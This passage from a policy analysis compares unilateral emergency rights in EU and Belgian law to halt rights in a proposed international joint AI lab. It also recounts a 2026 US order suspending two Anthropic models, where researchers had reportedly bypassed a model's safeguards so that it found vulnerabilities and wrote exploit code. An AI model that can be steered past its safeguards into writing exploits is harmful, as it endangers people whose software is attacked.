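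Patterns also take time to appear. The European court had seven arrests to consider in Navalny's case, but a member of a joint lab might call only one halt in the whole project, when a delay would help it most. A single halt after a lost vote is about as suspicious as Merabishvili's arrest, and the judges didn't think that arrest was enough to prove bad faith.

Conduct is most useful as evidence of bad faith when the lab's rules already say what a member must and must not do during a halt. A charter could forbid a member that calls a halt to negotiate over anything else while it is in force, and require that member to share its evidence with at least one reviewer and stop expanding its own training. Reviewers would then only have to decide whether the member had broken one of these rules. The other members would still have to agree to impose the penalty, and governments have generally been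 reluctant to punish one another.

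## How governments have used emergency rights that are reviewed only afterwards

Governments have long been reluctant to punish one another over checks at Europe's internal borders. The 29 countries of the Schengen area have abolished routine passport checks between them, but any of them can bring the checks back without anyone else's approval if it sees a serious threat to public order or internal security. It must notify the other countries and the European Commission, the EU's executive, normally four weeks ahead. If the threat is sudden, it can bring the checks back immediately and notify them at the same time. The Commission calls this a "prerogative of the Member States", although it monitors the controls and must in certain cases give an opinion on whether they are necessary and proportionate.

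A joint lab that let halts take effect first and judged them later would work in much the same way.

### Twenty years of border controls

The first notification came in October 2006, when France checked travellers on the Spanish border for one day because of a gathering of young Basque radicals. Most early uses were similarly short, with countries checking passports for a few days around a summit or a football tournament. Governments sent only about three dozen notifications before September 2015, when Germany and Austria brought back checks as large numbers of refugees arrived. By 10 August 2026, the list in the European Commission's *Member States' notifications of the temporary reintroduction of border control* (2026) had reached number 500.

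That number is higher than the number of separate emergencies, because each renewal counts again and many entries date from the pandemic. But the renewals are the main problem. Of the latest 50 entries, which go back to November 2024, about four in five extend existing controls, and only five concern a single event, such as a G7 summit or a Champions League match in Naples. Germany and Austria have repeatedly renewed their controls since 2015, under rules that for most of that time normally limited them to six months.

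It's hard to say how many of these controls were pretexts, because nobody has reviewed them one by one. The stated reasons do sometimes look as if officials had chosen them to fit a decision they had already made. Italy justified its checks on the Slovenian border partly by the Catholic Church's Jubilee year, then by the Jubilee and the Winter Olympics. Both ended, and in June 2026 Italy renewed the checks for another six months without them. Denmark has kept checking its border with Germany while the Middle Eastern conflict it cites has changed from Israel and Hamas to Israel and Iran, and then to the United States and Israel against Iran. (Those wars did happen, and Italy and Denmark also cited terrorism and organised crime throughout.)

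The timing can be suspicious too. Germany extended its checks to all its land borders in September 2024, six days before a state election in Brandenburg in which migration was a major issue. But a man had stabbed three people to death in Solingen a few weeks earlier, and the suspect was a Syrian asylum seeker whom Germany had tried to deport. The government could have been motivated by both fear and the election.

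The two newest entries look most like retaliation. On 1 August 2026 Italy began checking arrivals by air and sea from Spain, citing large-scale irregular entries into Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast. A week later Spain began checking arrivals by air and sea from Italy, citing "recent developments" and the movement of migrants within the Schengen area. Neither government called its measure a reprisal. Members of a joint lab could similarly respond to one another's halts with halts of their own, each citing safety.

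Some governments do end emergency measures when the danger has passed. Slovakia introduced checks on its borders with Hungary and Austria in April 2025 because of an outbreak of foot and mouth disease. It extended them to July but lifted them in May. This is the only one of the latest 50 entries that the Commission has marked as ended early.

#### What the courts did

In 2019 Austrian police twice stopped a man at the Slovenian border, and the authorities fined him €36 for crossing without showing a travel document. He challenged the checks. In April 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a state could continue border checks beyond six months only if it faced a new threat, and that it could not fine travellers for refusing checks that broke this limit. The Austrian regional court then found no new threat and ruled the checks on him unlawful.

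Austria kept renewing its controls, and its current notification for the Slovenian border runs to September 2026. In March 2025 a Bavarian court found that German police had unlawfully checked a train passenger coming from Austria in June 2022, but Germany also continued its checks. In both cases the traveller won a ruling about a check that was already over. A challenge to the French controls failed in July 2022, because France's highest administrative court accepted that an old threat could count as new if its character had changed.

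A joint lab that let members renew a halt only for a new danger would have the same problem. A government can nearly always present an old worry as a new danger, and judges who are wary of second-guessing governments on security may accept this. The rule would work better if it required a new test result, which other members can check.

#### What the Commission did

The European Commission can take a state to the Court of Justice for breaking EU law. It is not publicly known to have done so over internal border controls, although some have lasted nearly eleven years. A later Commission report on its talks with the states concerned expressly did not assess their notifications, and left open what the Commission might do in future.

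Governments had ignored a six-month limit on controls, and in 2024 EU lawmakers raised it to two years, with up to a third year allowed in a "major exceptional situation". In return, states have to assess the risk when they extend controls beyond six months, and the Commission has to give an opinion once the controls have lasted more than twelve.

In June 2026 the Commission issued opinions on the internal border controls of nine countries: Austria, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Slovenia and Sweden (EUAA, *EU Commission issues opinions on prolonged reintroduction of internal border controls*). It accepted that the countries had legitimate concerns about security and migration. But Magnus Brunner, the commissioner responsible, said they could now work towards phasing out the checks (quoted in European Commission, 2026). The next step was to consult the countries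 on how to put the opinions into practice (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission issues opinions on temporary internal border controls in Schengen Area*).

Within six weeks four of the nine had begun new periods of control. The Netherlands and Austria chose periods of about four and three months, down from six. The shorter periods may be a small effect of the opinions, but new EU asylum rules that took effect on 12 June could equally explain them. Slovenia's checks expired on 11 June and it had not renewed them by August, but it had chosen that date in December, long before the Commission's opinion.

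Nobody has fined a government or taken away its right to reintroduce border controls, and in the Austrian case only the traveller faced a penalty.

### National bans on approved crops

EU countries approve genetically modified crops jointly, and an approval normally covers the whole Union. The directive on these crops had a safeguard clause that let any country provisionally ban an approved crop on its own territory if new information gave it detailed grounds to think the crop was a risk to health or the environment. The country had to tell the Commission and the other countries at once and supply its evidence. The EU then decided whether the ban could stay.

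Unlike with border controls, an expert body examined the evidence. In 2004 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviewed what Austria, France, Germany, Greece and Luxembourg had submitted to support eight bans on maize and oilseed rape, and found no new science that would change the original assessments. The Commission therefore proposed ordering the five countries to lift the bans. In June 2005 the environment ministers of all the member states, including those five, rejected all eight proposals by a qualified majority, the large weighted majority that EU decisions usually need.

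Most of the ministers who voted to keep the bans came from countries that had none. They may have distrusted EFSA, which was new, or thought a country should be free to refuse a crop whatever the experts found. Some may have wanted to keep the option of a ban for themselves. In each case the experts' finding did not matter, because the governments made the final decision.

The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization. In 2006 a WTO panel found that none of the nine national bans it reviewed, in six countries, rested on a proper risk assessment. Several of the bans continued, and EU ministers again refused to lift Austrian bans in December 2006 and March 2009.

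A government can get around a court's annulment of an emergency measure by adopting the measure again, as France did with its ban on the maize MON 810. France banned the maize in 2008, and its highest administrative court annulled the ban in November 2011. The government reinstated it in March 2012, just before sowing. The court annulled that ban in August 2013, and the government issued another in March 2014. The August ruling came too late for farmers, who need to know in spring what they can plant. In a joint lab, a member free to call another halt after each ruling could likewise control the schedule, even if reviewers condemned every halt.

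#### A test of the stated reasons

In 2015 the EU let countries ban growing an approved crop for reasons such as farm policy, land use and social or economic effects, so they no longer had to claim a danger that EFSA had missed. Within months 17 member states had opted out for their whole territory, and Belgium and the United Kingdom for some regions.

This suggests that many of the earlier bans also had motives that the safeguard clause didn't recognise, such as public dislike of the technology or a wish to protect organic farmers. It doesn't prove that the scientific reasons were insincere, because many of the 17 had never used the clause, and a government that honestly feared for the environment would also choose the route that needed less evidence. Still, if a charter accepts only one kind of reason, members with other reasons will present them as that kind. A joint lab that allowed members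 to delay a run openly for political reasons, at a fixed price, might receive fewer political halts presented as safety concerns, and its reviewers could take the remaining safety halts more seriously.

EU lawmakers eventually changed the rules on border controls and crops to fit what governments were doing. They lengthened the time limit for border controls and stopped requiring governments to give a scientific reason for refusing a crop.

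### Two rights that hardly anyone uses

Belgium's constitution has included an "alarm-bell procedure" since 1970 to protect Dutch and French speakers from being outvoted by each other. Three-quarters of the members of either language group in a house of parliament can suspend a bill by signing a motion declaring that it could seriously damage relations between the two communities. The bill then goes to the cabinet, which has equal numbers of Dutch-speaking and French-speaking ministers, with the possible exception of the prime minister. The cabinet has 30 days to give a reasoned opinion, and parliament then votes. A language group can use the procedure only once on the same bill.

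French-speaking members of the Belgian parliament have used the alarm bell procedure twice. In 1985 they objected to a bill about a college in Limburg, a Dutch-speaking province, and in 2010 to a plan to split the electoral district around Brussels. The second motion came just after the government had resigned, and parliament dissolved itself within days. No reviewer had to decide whether either motion was made in good faith, because the procedure accepts the objection as given and asks the cabinet to find a compromise.

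The EU has had an emergency brake in criminal justice since the Lisbon Treaty took effect in December 2009. If a government thinks a proposed directive would affect fundamental aspects of its criminal justice system, it can have the proposal referred to the heads of state and government, and work on it is suspended for up to four months. If the leaders agree, the proposal goes back to the ministers; otherwise, any nine countries that want the law can adopt it among themselves. No government is publicly known to have used the brake.

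No government has used its right to demand an inspection under the chemical weapons treaty either. These rights may still have had an effect. A minister can get a clause removed by mentioning the brake in a negotiation, and nobody would record that as a use. A low count could therefore mean that governments showed restraint, that the rights were useless, or that threats to use them often worked.

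### The order against Anthropic's models in June 2026

The nearest AI case is the export-control order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. On 9 June, the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted users. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everybody.

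The order stopped deployment. It did not stop Anthropic from training other models.

The government did not publish the order or disclose a specific finding. In a letter that Reuters saw, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick mentioned the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Anthropic learned informally that the government had become aware of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

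#### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) appeared the same day. The company complied but objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the bypass, and that nobody had shown it one that led to harm. It said the vulnerabilities were all minor and that other public models could find them too. It thought no developer could protect perfectly against such bypasses, so applying the same standard to everybody would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided that it followed a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

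Administration officials blamed Anthropic's conduct for the export controls. One told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had led to them (Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another told Politico that the controls were a last resort after officials had begged the company for hours to cooperate. Politico also reported that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

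Anthropic later tested its claim about other models, and the results support it. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried could write the same exploit code. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. But Anthropic ran the test itself, and it covered only one bypass. The government may have been worried about what the next bypass would unlock in a model that, without its safeguards, was better at hacking than nearly all human experts.

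#### How access came back

On 26 June, the government allowed more than 100 US companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place", according to *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block* (Zimmermann, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

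Anthropic's new filter blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also refused harmless coding requests more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to future models, quick notice of serious bypasses, staff for joint research and a significant amount of computing power. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that it remained unclear which technical or policy changes had met the department's concerns.

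It is suspicious when a member lifts a halt after winning a concession, but these concessions mostly concerned the danger the government had cited. The government's earlier dispute with Anthropic is more suspicious. In February the Defense Department announced that it would label the company a supply-chain risk, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the June order as part of a bitter four-month standoff. The government may still have honestly feared hacking, and nothing made public since shows whether that fear or the grievance mattered more.

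#### Reviews that never reached the question

On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, requested the Commerce Department's legal authority, technical evaluation, review process and criteria for restoring access. They asked for a reply by 26 June (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026)). No public reply is known.

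At a hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, said that no other agencies had reviewed the order, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the law did not require them to, because the department had sent a private letter to one company instead of using its normal licensing process. He said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, which another part of the department handles, but he didn't publish that evaluation. Kessler also said that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit models if they did not follow the voluntary scheme for sharing models before release.

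The courts have ruled only on the separate Pentagon dispute. *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho) reports that in August a California judge permanently blocked one supply-chain designation for violating the company's constitutional rights, while in September an appeals court upheld another. Those designations lasted long enough for judges to rule on them, but the June order lasted 19 days, and no court, inspector or committee is publicly known to have found it justified or unjustified. Nobody has paid a penalty, and Anthropic isn't known to have received compensation.

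The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that the government make a written finding of broad and ongoing harm before any such order and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would end automatically after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. The time limit would have made no difference to the June order, which ended sooner, but reviewers could have compared the written finding with Amazon's report and Anthropic's tests. Without such a record, a short halt in a joint lab could also escape judgment altogether.

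An order like the one in June could also bypass the charter of any joint lab. In Forethought's project, it could shut Dutch or Japanese engineers out of a model that their own governments partly owned, and might stop the training run, without the United States using its right to halt under the charter. To prevent this, the founders would need a treaty that took precedence over their national export controls.

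### Why governments overuse some rights and leave others alone

| Right | Who can use it | What the others can do about it | Known uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border controls | One government | Give an opinion, or sue | 500 notifications in 20 years |
| Crop bans under the safeguard clause | One government | Order an end to the ban, unless most ministers object | Nine bans in the WTO case alone |
| Alarm bell | Three-quarters of a language group | Pass the bill after the cabinet's opinion | Two in more than 50 years |
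| Criminal justice brake | One government | Adopt the law without that country | None |

The number of people who must agree doesn't explain the pattern by itself. The alarm bell requires dozens of politicians from rival parties to agree, which surely limits its use, but any one government can pull the criminal justice brake.

What a party gains by using the right seems to matter more. A government that brings back border checks gets what it wants the same day and can keep it by renewing the checks. The brake and the alarm bell lead only to a pause and a discussion, after which the others may go ahead. A Belgian language group can ring the bell only once on the same bill, whereas France was able to ban the same maize three times.

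Who bears the harm also matters. Border checks and crop bans are often popular at home, and much of the harm falls on commuters, neighbouring countries and seed companies. Ringing the alarm bell, by contrast, can bring down a coalition government that includes the group's own parties.

A training halt would share features of both. Every member loses time when a run stops, and the member that stopped it has to face its partners at the next meeting. But if two weeks of idle chips cost the project $100 million, a founder with a 2% stake would bear only $2 million of that. A small founder with AI companies of its own might gain much more than that from the delay, and would then have nearly the same incentives as a government reintroducing border checks.

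Governments that could object to a neighbour's border controls often have their own. Germany checks travellers from Denmark, the Netherlands and Poland, and all three check travellers from Germany. EU law lets one state sue another, but a government that did so would invite a suit in return. In a nine-member lab where every member has the right to halt training, members might also be lenient in judging an abusive halt, because the same standard would apply to their own halts.

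These cases are too few and too different to show which feature explains the outcomes. Governments also disagree constantly about migration and farming, which gives them a reason for emergency measures every year, while few criminal justice directives threaten any country's legal system. A lab whose members constantly disagreed about how fast to build AI would be closer to the migration and farming cases, and a design borrowed from the alarm bell might not work there. The lab could still adapt the limit of one use per bill by allowing each member one halt in each stage of training, and a second only if there is a new test result.
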